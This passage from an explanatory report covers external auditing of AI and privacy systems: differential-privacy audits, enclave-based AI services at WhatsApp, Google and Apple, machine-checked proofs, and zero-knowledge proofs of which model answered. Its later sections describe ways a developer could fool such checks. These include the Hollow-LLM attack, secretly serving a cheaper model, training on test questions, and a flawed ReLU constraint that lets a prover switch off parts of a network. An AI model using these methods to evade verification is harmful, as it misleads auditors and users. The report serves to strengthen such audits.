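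*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also identifies conditions under which one run is not enough. It treats an audit as a message sent through a noisy channel.

Auditors with less access get worse results. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) sets out the usual distinction between white-box auditors, who see the model's weights throughout training and can tamper with individual updates, and black-box auditors, who can only add training examples and look at the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box audits using one training run give much looser limits and may understate the risk in the deployments where outsiders most need a reliable audit.

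### Testing the code of open libraries

Attacks on finished models also don't reveal where a bug is, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to repair the system. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a tool that inspects a program while it runs. The tool runs the program on one dataset and saves the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program again with the same random numbers on a dataset that differs in one record, and replaces the output of each noisy step with the saved one.

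The rest of the program should now behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data have leaked into a part of the program that no noise protects. The tool also checks whether the extra record changed the input to any noisy step by more than the programmer allowed for, which would mean the noise is too weak. These tests take little enough computation that developers can run them every time they change their code.

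The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from its data but then accidentally ran a calculation on the original data. Synthcity could set the noise to zero under certain settings. The MOSTLY AI engine sometimes analysed a column of data twice but counted the privacy loss only once, so the true epsilon was double the reported one. Opacus, a library for training neural networks, used the exact size of the dataset in a way that could affect privacy for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, but it was still there.

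The tool found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library that the team tested. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that those parts are free of violations, because the tool only checks the datasets and program paths that the auditor tries. The team also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the faulty ones may contain more.

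All of this requires reading and modifying the code and controlling its random numbers. Anyone with the right skills can do that with an open library. Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether a company uses the library correctly, or uses it at all.

### Apple's closed system

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy when collecting user data. It did not publish its epsilon, although academics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for details. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the value without Apple's help in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

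The team could do this because Apple added the noise on each user's own device before sending the data. They translated the Mac program into readable code, stepped through it with a debugger, changed its settings to see what happened, and examined the reports it prepared for Apple.

Each piece of data had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic practice. But the system could send several pieces a day:

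| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total was 16 a day. The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over, so the total over a device's lifetime had no limit. It could reach 480 after 30 days.

These figures are the most the system permitted, and actual losses could be much smaller. The feature for links did not seem to work on Macs yet, which reduced the daily maximum there to 6. Apple also said it sent no user identifiers with the reports, which may make it harder to combine one person's data over time. Tang and colleagues left that question for later work.

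The team was much more certain of the settings than of the correctness of the algorithms, which was hard to verify from the compiled program alone. iPhones were harder to study than Macs, and the team had to get the settings files from a phone with its security restrictions removed. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29. Apple could make such a change without telling anyone, so an outside check goes out of date quickly.

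### Who can audit a closed AI model

Tang and colleagues' approach would not work for a model trained in a company's data centre, because outsiders have no copy of the training program to reverse-engineer. An auditor would need the company to provide the code or run it on request, allow canaries in the training data, and pay for or share the computing power. How much of each is enough depends on the audit, but canaries have to go in before training starts, so an auditor cannot add them after the model is released.

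The statistical skills for these audits are more common than access to the models. Tramèr, Steinke and several of their co-authors worked at Google, but Lu and most of his colleagues were at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Cebere's team came from universities, a French state research institute and privacy companies. Researchers like these could audit a commercial model if its developer gave them access.

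The auditor also has to confirm that the developer trained the model on data with the canaries still in it, which takes trustworthy records of the training run or someone present to watch it. Canaries are often odd-looking, like the mislabelled digit with a checkerboard in its corner, so a developer could spot them and quietly remove them before training. The auditor's guesses would then be no better than chance, as if the model were perfectly private.

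Publishing epsilon would be an easier first step. In 2017, Tang and colleagues cited a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan for a public "Epsilon Registry". NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* announces a draft plan for a similar database, hosted by NIST, in which contributors describe how organisations use differential privacy. Such a registry could save researchers from having to extract settings from a compiled program. But it could also list incorrect values. In early 2022, an entry for Backpropagation Clipping would have listed the claimed epsilon of 0.21, which was too low.

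## Checking private AI services that run in secure enclaves

An AI model has to read a person's private messages to summarise them, so differential privacy does not help with this task. Computing on encrypted text would keep the messages hidden, but Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) considered the known methods many orders of magnitude too slow for modern AI models in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Apple, Google and Meta therefore run models inside secure enclaves, and design these services so that even their own administrators cannot read what users send.

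A secure enclave's protection depends on both hardware and software, but outsiders are better able to check the software. They can compare two program files exactly, but as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out, nobody has a scalable way to verify that a chip matches its design.

### One request, step by step

WhatsApp's Private Processing service can summarise a user's unread messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, outlined the path of a request in April 2025:

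1. The app gets a token. Meta's server confirms that the app is genuine and signs the token without seeing it, so Meta can't later connect the token to the user. The user has to trust the app. Its source code is not public, but a skilled outsider can take the app apart to see what it does.
2. The app sends its traffic through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. The user has to trust the two companies not to pool what they know, and outsiders have no good way to check that. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, note that Fastly's contractual obligations are to Meta and not to WhatsApp's users, so the users ultimately depend on Fastly's concern for its reputation.
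3. The app asks the enclave for an attestation. The processor, made by AMD, signs a report that contains a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software the enclave loaded. The report also contains a fingerprint of an encryption key that this software generated. The user has to trust AMD to certify only genuine processors, and the processor to keep its signing key secret. Few people outside AMD can check either.
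4. The app compares the measurement with a public log of approved software, whose entries a third company, Cloudflare, signs. The user has to trust that the approved software is harmless. Meta planned to let anyone who accepts its terms download the software images and study them. Only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see the model files and the models' standing instructions.
5. The app encrypts the messages to the enclave. The processor has vouched for the enclave's key, so Meta's other servers can pass the messages along but can't read them. A cryptographer who has studied the app and the protocol can check this step.
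6. The enclave passes the messages to a model in a second enclave, a model in a third enclave checks the summary, and the app receives it. The user has to trust all three enclaves to forget the messages. Cryptography can't force a computer to delete anything, so a checker has to study the software.

Approved software with a backdoor would still pass the attestation check.

### Two reviews of WhatsApp's service

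Meta hired two security firms to look for such problems before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits review, which took 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 and covered the design, infrastructure and code. The reviewers had all of Meta's source code for the service and could experiment on running machines. Bakos Lang's team at NCC Group spent 115 person-days over the first half of the year, mostly reading source code. Neither team examined Fastly's or Cloudflare's systems, and the Trail of Bits team did not attempt physical attacks.

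Hess and colleagues reported 28 issues, 8 of them high severity. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 and rated 3 as medium risk and the rest lower. Most of the important issues were of four kinds.

The enclave loaded certain settings and a description of the machine's hardware, neither of which the processor had included in the enclave's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to change what the enclave did, and the attestation would have looked normal. Meta now restricts the settings to harmless values and verifies the hardware description when the enclave starts.

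The app also accepted what the processor reported about its security patches without checking it against AMD's signed certificate. Nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

Other faults concerned the log of approved software. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and the app did not check which log an entry came from.

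Finally, Meta supplied the keys that the app used to encrypt traffic for the relay route. It could have given one user an unusual configuration and used it to recognise that user's requests. Fastly now distributes the keys.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues in the Trail of Bits report and partly fixed 4. It left the other 8 unfixed, all of them low-severity or informational, and explained why. Of the high-severity issues, it fixed 6 and partly fixed 2. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, which is true only if those 2 partly fixed issues don't count as such vulnerabilities. The full report is also inconsistent about an issue with the fingerprints of private files, which is resolved according to the summary but unresolved according to the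 detailed entry and the report's totals.

Meta fixed 16 of NCC Group's 21 findings. It was still working on one and accepted the risk of the other four.

heise online's *Writing Help* added the two firms' totals together and reported 49 vulnerabilities. That counts some faults twice, since both teams found them. They often disagreed about how serious these were:

| Fault | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) |
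|---|---|---|
| The app takes the processor's word for its patches | High | Low |
| The app doesn't check that the processor belongs to Meta | High | Low |
| The app can confuse different types of approved software | High | Low |
| Meta can single out users through the relay keys | Medium | Medium |
| Approvals of old software never expire | Informational | Medium |

The ratings differ partly because NCC Group combines the harm a fault could do and the difficulty of exploiting it into one score, whereas Trail of Bits rates difficulty separately. But this can't explain the last row, where NCC Group was stricter. A customer who saw only one of the reports could easily misjudge how much experts agree.

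### Google's Private AI Compute

NCC Group also reviewed Private AI Compute, which lets phones use larger AI models in Google's data centres. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review in 2025, including 15 on the public report. They did not examine the enclave platform or the phone apps that use the service.

Anderson and colleagues listed 11 findings, including 3 of medium risk. The most serious for privacy was that Google might be able to work out who sent a request from its timing, for example if only one person was using the service at that moment. Google replied that the number of users makes this difficult. The report lists the status of every finding as "Reported", so it doesn't show which faults Google has fixed.

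Google's design requires users to trust Google more than WhatsApp's design requires them to trust Meta. WhatsApp's app checks the attestation itself. In Google's system, the phone encrypts its data to a key held in a Google key store, and a central system called Borg Prime checks the attestation before the enclave can use that key. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this design protects users well against a rogue employee. The design can't protect users if Google as a whole decides to read their data, because Google could have Borg Prime authorise altered software. Anderson and colleagues thought this power was unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run the models.

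Google publishes fingerprints of the software on its servers. An outsider who has a fingerprint but not the program can tell that something has changed, but not what. At the time of the review, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to trace the fingerprints back to source code, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether anyone had compromised the service.

The admitted auditors also depended on Google's help. They wanted to confirm that crashing programs do not save copies of their memory, which might contain users' data. They did not have permission to check this themselves, so Google shared a screen and showed them that no copy appeared when each of three programs crashed. They also went through more than 370 connections to other Google services, but knew little about most of those services and could give them only a light check.

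In its reply, Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases and to extend its bug bounty to the service.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple gives uninvited researchers more to inspect. It publishes the images of its server software and part of the source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also introduced a Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that lets researchers run the server software on their own Macs. They can use attestation to confirm that Apple's servers run the same software.

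Apple encourages this work with a bug bounty for security flaws. A bounty can attract people the company would never have thought to hire, and they don't need a contract or an invitation. But the company decides which flaws qualify, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that the software is safe, because few people may have looked. People searching for flaws also need something to study. Hess and colleagues urged Meta to publish tools for running its enclave images on rented cloud machines, so that its bounty would attract useful work.

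Researchers at two German universities carried out the most detailed independent check of Apple's service. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones that sends requests to Apple's servers. The team, which included two master's students, used a Mac mini with some security features turned off and a special iPhone that Apple provides for security research.

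They found that the devices follow Apple's published protocol, with some deviations. A device first gets a long-lived token from Apple and exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens. Each request uses up one of these and also carries the long-lived token in encrypted form. The researchers altered the tokens and watched how Apple's servers reacted:

- The servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
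- They accepted one-time tokens together with a long-lived token from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation said that they checked for this.
- They accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out. Apple's published source code contains a check of the signature, but the servers did not seem to be using it.

These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service more than they weaken users' privacy. A bigger privacy risk is that each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the device's long-lived token, revealing which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving the pieces needed to make the link only to the server that handles the request.

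The researchers also sent the service more than 40,000 test requests and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is only weak evidence that Apple deletes users' data, because a server that secretly kept every request could give the same answers.

Dittmar and colleagues reported everything to Apple before they presented the work on 30 June 2026. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

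Also in 2026, Apple began to extend the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip, whereas Apple had previously used only its own chips. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It promised to publish all the software images and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode through its bounty programme.

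But much of the earlier checking does not apply to different hardware and newly integrated software. Apple also said the new system would reach its full protections only gradually, over a summer preview period, so a researcher who tested it early would have tested a weaker system than the one Apple described.

### Why outsiders need reproducible builds

Source code is much easier to study than the finished program, which a compiler produces by turning the code into processor instructions. But phones check the fingerprint of the finished program. With a reproducible build, reviewers can compile the source code themselves and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint.

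Suppose a researcher reads the source code of an enclave image and finds nothing that stores users' messages. The log gives the image's fingerprint as 5d2 (again invented and much shortened). If the build is reproducible, she can compile the source code herself and get 5d2, which shows that the code she read is the code the enclave loads. If it isn't reproducible, she might get a91. She couldn't tell from the fingerprints whether the cause was harmless, such as a date the compiler put in the file or a slightly different version of a tool, or a backdoor that someone added after the source code was published.

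Outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds or Meta's enclave images. They can still study the finished programs, but this takes longer and requires rarer skills. Apple's programs also lack the function and variable names that would make them easier to understand.

Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducibility at Meta a high-severity issue. Some components of the enclave image came from stored files that had not been built automatically from source code, so an insider could have replaced one with a subtly altered version. Meta responded by automating its builds and recording where each file came from. This makes it harder for a lone employee to tamper with the image, but outsiders still have to trust Meta's records. Meta said it was working towards builds that are easier to reproduce.

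Reproducible builds are feasible for at least some enclave software. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* gives the example of Intel's TDX modules, which help isolate enclaves on Intel processors and have public source code, extensive documentation and reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta start with reproducible builds of individual components. They also recommended publishing source code before the builds are reproducible, so that researchers can learn what the software is supposed to do.

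Even a reproducible build might not have exposed Apple's unused signature check. If a setting turned the check off, the program could still match its source code. Dittmar and colleagues found the problem by testing the live service.

### What an accountant's opinion covers

Apple also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which issued a SOC 3 (System and Organization Controls) report on Private Cloud Compute on 25 June 2026. The report follows the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching mistakes and misconduct. The company's management asserts that its controls worked, and the accountant tests that assertion and gives an opinion.

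EY examined the controls over provisioning, the process by which Apple prepares a server and gives it the certificate it needs to handle requests. Each server must first pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates. Apple's requirements include a record of who has had custody of the hardware and confirmation that the chip is genuine. EY concluded that the controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments.

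An accountant's audit of a company's controls is different from a code review. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every software update. An accountant might take a sample of the year's updates and look for two approvals on each. If two engineers had approved an update that secretly copied users' messages, the accountant would find that the control had worked. A code reviewer might find the copying, but would not know whether the company had skipped the approvals for some other update.

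The two kinds of check can complement each other. The security firms could not tell from code whether someone had tampered with a processor on its way to the data centre, and Hess and colleagues advised Meta to keep custody records for its processors. An accountant is well suited to checking such records.

EY's opinion is narrow. It expressly excludes the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services, and EY did not examine physical security at the three outside companies that house some of Apple's servers. The SOC 3 report describes a system that uses Apple's own chips, so the opinion does not cover the new machines at Google. Unlike the security firms' reports, it does not list individual tests or any faults they revealed.

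The report is also meant only for Apple, its business customers and members of its research device programme. Anyone else, including an ordinary iPhone user, can read it only if they agree not to rely on it or to mention EY publicly in connection with it.

Users may not notice such limits. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* describes a study of more than 800 non-experts, who were more comfortable sharing data with more transparent enclave services. Many had misconceptions about what transparency achieves. Adding one minute to the introductory video at least halved the rate of these misconceptions, so companies could prevent many of them.

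### Attacks on the hardware

Academic researchers have repeatedly shown that a processor's attestation cannot always be trusted. Some have extracted secret keys from AMD processors with older firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Others have used physical access to defeat the protections of both AMD and Intel enclaves.

An attacker with a processor's signing key can forge an attestation for approved software while running something else. Even if the approved software had no flaws and its build was reproducible, the phone would find the right measurement in the log and send its messages to the attacker.

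AMD does not claim that its design withstands advanced physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered such attacks improbable because they require physical access, special equipment and expertise. But physical access is less of an obstacle for the company that owns the machines, and these services are supposed to protect users from that company's own staff.

If WhatsApp had continued to accept any suitable AMD processor, an outside attacker could have bought one and worked on it in private. Bakos Lang and colleagues assumed in their favourable judgment that the app would accept only processors belonging to Meta, a protection Meta had not finished when their review ended. Trail of Bits later reported that Meta had published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs.

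Such a list is useful because AMD has no system for revoking the certificate of an individual processor. If researchers show that someone has stolen one processor's key, Meta can stop accepting that processor. Apple keeps a similar ledger of its machines at Google. Apple also requires attestations backed by hardware from at least two independent vendors for the components that could do the most harm, so breaking one vendor's chip should not be enough to defeat the check.

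### Can a few reviewers protect everyone?

The best argument for these services is that users don't need to examine the enclave software themselves, which hardly any ever will. Everybody's phone accepts only software in the same log, so if one expert finds a backdoor there, everyone can benefit. A company that wanted to spy on a single journalist would have to put the spying software in the log. An expert might then find it, and the company could not deny having approved it.

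The WhatsApp reviews partly support this argument. A few consultants from two firms found serious faults, and Meta fixed most of them before they could affect users who had never heard of either firm. But the argument depends on several conditions that the services do not fully meet.

Everyone has to see the same log. Hess and colleagues described WhatsApp's log as append-only, meaning nobody can remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no sign of the Merkle trees that usually make this possible. As far as they could tell, Cloudflare only signed the entries and published them on its server. If so, Cloudflare could sign an entry for spying software and leave it off the public list, and the targeted phone would accept it. Users would be relying on Cloudflare's honesty as well as on the experts.

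The experts also need to be able to read the log's contents. When NCC Group reviewed Google's service, outsiders could see only fingerprints of the server software. Meta keeps the model files and instructions confidential. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing copies with a third party, so that an investigator could later find out exactly what the enclaves had been running.

Somebody has to keep reviewing these services for as long as they exist. The two WhatsApp reviews took about 175 working days in total, and Meta was still changing the software at the time. Later reviews could concentrate on the changes. Few experts may be available to do them, since five of the eight people named on NCC Group's WhatsApp report are also named on its Google report.

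Even good reviewers miss problems. The unmeasured hardware description, which Hess and colleagues rated as high severity, does not appear in the titles of NCC Group's findings. NCC Group listed unnecessary network connections that could have leaked data, but these do not appear in the titles of the Trail of Bits findings. The teams may have seen different versions of the code, which could explain some of the differences, but a third team would probably still have found more.

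Reviewers also need to find faults quickly, because phones accept new software as soon as it is in the log, even if no one has examined it. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to commit to publishing each new image within a fixed time. If Meta has to withhold an image, for example to avoid revealing a security flaw, they want a contracted reviewer to examine the changes and publish a conclusion.

Once someone finds a fault in a version of the software, phones have to stop accepting that version. Hess and colleagues suggested that approvals might last only 24 hours, and Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that limits of about a week are common for similar certificates. Meta chose 90 days. An insider could keep using a version with a known fault until its last approval expires, unless a revocation reaches the phone first.

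## Checking formal and cryptographic proofs

The reviewers of WhatsApp's and Google's services could report the faults they found but could not show that none were left. Formal verification can show this for a stated property, because a proof that code meets its specification covers every input. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that this includes strange cases nobody thought to test. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks each step of the proof.

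### What a machine-checked proof changes

People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author or understanding the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the AI model Claude. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet.

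Besides running Lean, the certifiers confirmed that the proof's formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Checkers confirmed that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms, because an author could otherwise hide the conclusion among the assumptions. They also ran the proof through several independently written checking programs, in case one had a bug. These runs used an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

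Proofs about software need the same scrutiny of the statement, the assumptions and the checking program, but the statement is usually much harder to judge. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Succinct, a company that builds zero-knowledge software, had Claude write a Lean proof for a paper on cryptography. People spent most of their effort on the definitions and statements, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that for a full cryptographic protocol, someone may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean by hand, because no proof assistant can check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

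An experiment at Anthropic suggests that finding logic bugs depends heavily on knowing what the code is supposed to do. Researchers gave old versions of programs to the model Claude Mythos 5. The programs contained 21 known logic bugs, in which the code breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the two best methods found 11 and 8 of the bugs when the model had only the code. When the researchers also supplied the rule, the same methods found 20 and 21. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training, but that would have helped it with or without the rule.

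### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so a checker does not have to trust the compiler.

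Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example of what such a proof establishes. A single-threaded test program, built from a library for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Every part of that sentence limits the guarantee:

| Part of the guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A test program built from the library | Functions that the test program never calls |
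| Machine code for RISC-V | The same library compiled for the chips in most laptops and servers |
| Single-threaded | Faults that occur only when several threads run at once |
| Running in a model of Linux | Differences between the model and the real Linux |
| Inputs up to a set size | Larger inputs |
| No crash from a memory error | Wrong answers |

The limit on size can matter in practice. One bug that Claude found in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A proof that covered only inputs up to one megabyte could have been correct while that bug remained in the code.

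An outsider can recheck the proofs in Rocq without trusting Claude, Anthropic or Theorem. But Claude derived the specifications from tests that other people had written for another purpose, so someone also has to judge whether "does not crash" is the property that matters. Each library's maintainers are probably best placed to judge this because they know what its users rely on. Many may never have read a Rocq specification, though.

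### Bugs in verified software

Bugs in verified software tend to occur just outside the part that the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million fuzzing runs on a version of zlib, a compression library, that had a correctness proof in Lean. The runs exposed no memory faults in the verified code, but they did expose one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need, and a crash in an unverified parser. A fault in the runtime would be just as useful to an attacker as one in the verified code.

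Vendors and customers can disagree about what "verified" covers. In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the firm complains that Cryspen advertised its main library as formally verified, although the library had silently produced wrong results on some platforms in late 2025. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. This account comes from Cryspen's critic, but both sides could be right, since a library can contain both flawless verified code and faulty unverified code. A customer would need a list of the verified parts to judge how much assurance the label provided.

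### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

Whereas formal verification covers many possible runs of a program, a zero-knowledge proof concerns a single run. For an AI model, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights.
2. Software turns the model's computation into equations that connect the prompt, the weights, all the intermediate values and the reply. A set of values that satisfies every equation is called a witness.
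3. The developer produces a proof that it knows a witness for this prompt and reply. The proof doesn't reveal the weights.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check it on an ordinary computer.

Remote attestation can also protect a model's secrecy, but it requires trusting the chip's maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires trusting mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

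In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these costs:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
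| Storing a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.8 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Producing proofs | About 72 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary processing, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A journalist could check the proofs on a laptop. Producing them takes so much computation that a company would be unlikely to do it for every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving 1% of replies would add roughly 72 to 94% to the computation needed to process all replies, if these figures held for the company's own model.

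Suppose an auditor picks 100 replies at random after the company has sent them. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for one reply in ten, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At one reply in a hundred, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A company that switched models for only one customer would almost certainly escape detection, unless that customer asked for proofs.

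FlashProve is not ready for such audits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations, and that it hides the weights but not the model's architecture. It also proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model. Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which round differently, and small differences can change the next word. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice of token at every position, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check unless it changed how it serves its model.

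*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to prove the floating-point computation that actually ran by checking random pieces of it. Sampling weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a company could falsify just under half of the computation, or just under half of the words in every reply, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch crude cheating, such as sending a request to a smaller model, which makes practically all of the computation wrong. Lowering the tolerated share from a half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Proving is already slow at the default settings. For a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the prover took about 103 times as long as the model took to reply. A customer told only that a reply had "passed" would not know the tolerance, so an auditor has to read the specification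 here too.

### What an auditor could confirm without seeing the model

The most practical use may be to confirm that the model a company serves is the one that evaluators tested. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discussed this at length and thought it feasible with current methods. The evaluators would record the commitment of the model they tested, and customers would check replies against that commitment. If the company altered the model after the evaluation, the proofs would no longer match the commitment.

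Auditors could also check test scores. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) devised a way for a developer to prove that a model with secret weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test questions. This prevents the developer from inventing the score, but the developer could still train the model on the test questions beforehand, which would make the score misleading even though the proof is valid.

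A valid proof also does not show that the model is as large as advertised. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a developer commits to weights that are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. The model looks enormous but needs little computation, and the proofs are valid because the replies do come from the committed weights.

A proof of training would show that the committed weights result from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. An auditor could then confirm that a developer had added the right amount of noise for differential privacy, as the earlier method Confidential-DPproof aims to do. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models. Cost is a serious obstacle. If such a proof had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a training run that used $10 million of computing would add over $700 million to the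 cost.

Even if a proof of training took no extra computation, someone would still have to examine the data. A developer could commit to a dataset of private messages, label it "licensed books", and prove that it had trained the model on that dataset.

### Who has to check the proof system

An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof relies on the equations, the proof system and the program that checks the proof (the verifier). The prover, which creates the proof, can be faulty or dishonest without endangering soundness, because a correct verifier will reject false proofs. A faulty prover might still leak the model's weights, which is a concern for the developer. Anthropic has warned that even the time FlashProve takes to create a proof could reveal something about the weights.

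FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and has been proved, also in Lean, to accept only what the soundness theorem covers. Because it is slow, there is also a fast verifier in C++, which has no such proof but gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, also distinguishes FlashProve's proved protocol from its programs that have only been tested.

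The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are therefore three descriptions of the system, and Anthropic does not promise that they all agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the repository includes an interactive visualiser to help. An outsider would be better placed to do this than Anthropic, because Anthropic might one day use FlashProve to back claims about its own models. Anyone can obtain everything needed, and the weights are on Hugging Face under Meta's licence. But the repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, so a reviewer who finds a fault can't count on anyone to fix it.

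### A fault worked by hand

The equations are an easy place to make a mistake. Many neural networks use the function y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A programmer might notice that y always equals either 0 or x, and enforce only

y(y − x) = 0

If x is 5, the right answer, y = 5, satisfies the equation because 5 × (5 − 5) is 0. But y = 0 also satisfies it, because 0 × (0 − 5) is 0, so a developer could "prove" that max(0, 5) is 0. If x is −3, the right answer, 0, and the wrong answer, −3, both satisfy the equation. A dishonest developer could use this to switch off chosen parts of the network and still produce a valid proof that the committed model had written the reply.

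Adding the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x fixes the fault. The first rules out y = −3 when x is −3, and the second rules out y = 0 when x is 5.

These conditions are harder to enforce than they look, because proof systems work with equations, not inequalities, and their numbers return to zero on reaching a large prime. With a prime of 97, for example, −5 is the same as 92. To enforce y ≥ x for small numbers, the programmer can require the prover to write y − x with five binary digits, which can represent only 0 to 31. The equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces each digit b to be 0 or 1. If x is 5, the false answer y = 0 makes y − x equal to 92, which doesn't fit in five digits. If the programmer forgets to restrict even one digit, the prover can get a false answer accepted.

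Ordinary testing would not reveal the original fault, because an honest prover always supplies y = 5 when x is 5, so every test passes. To find the fault, the tester has to supply a wrong value for y and check whether the system rejects it.

### How well tools find such faults

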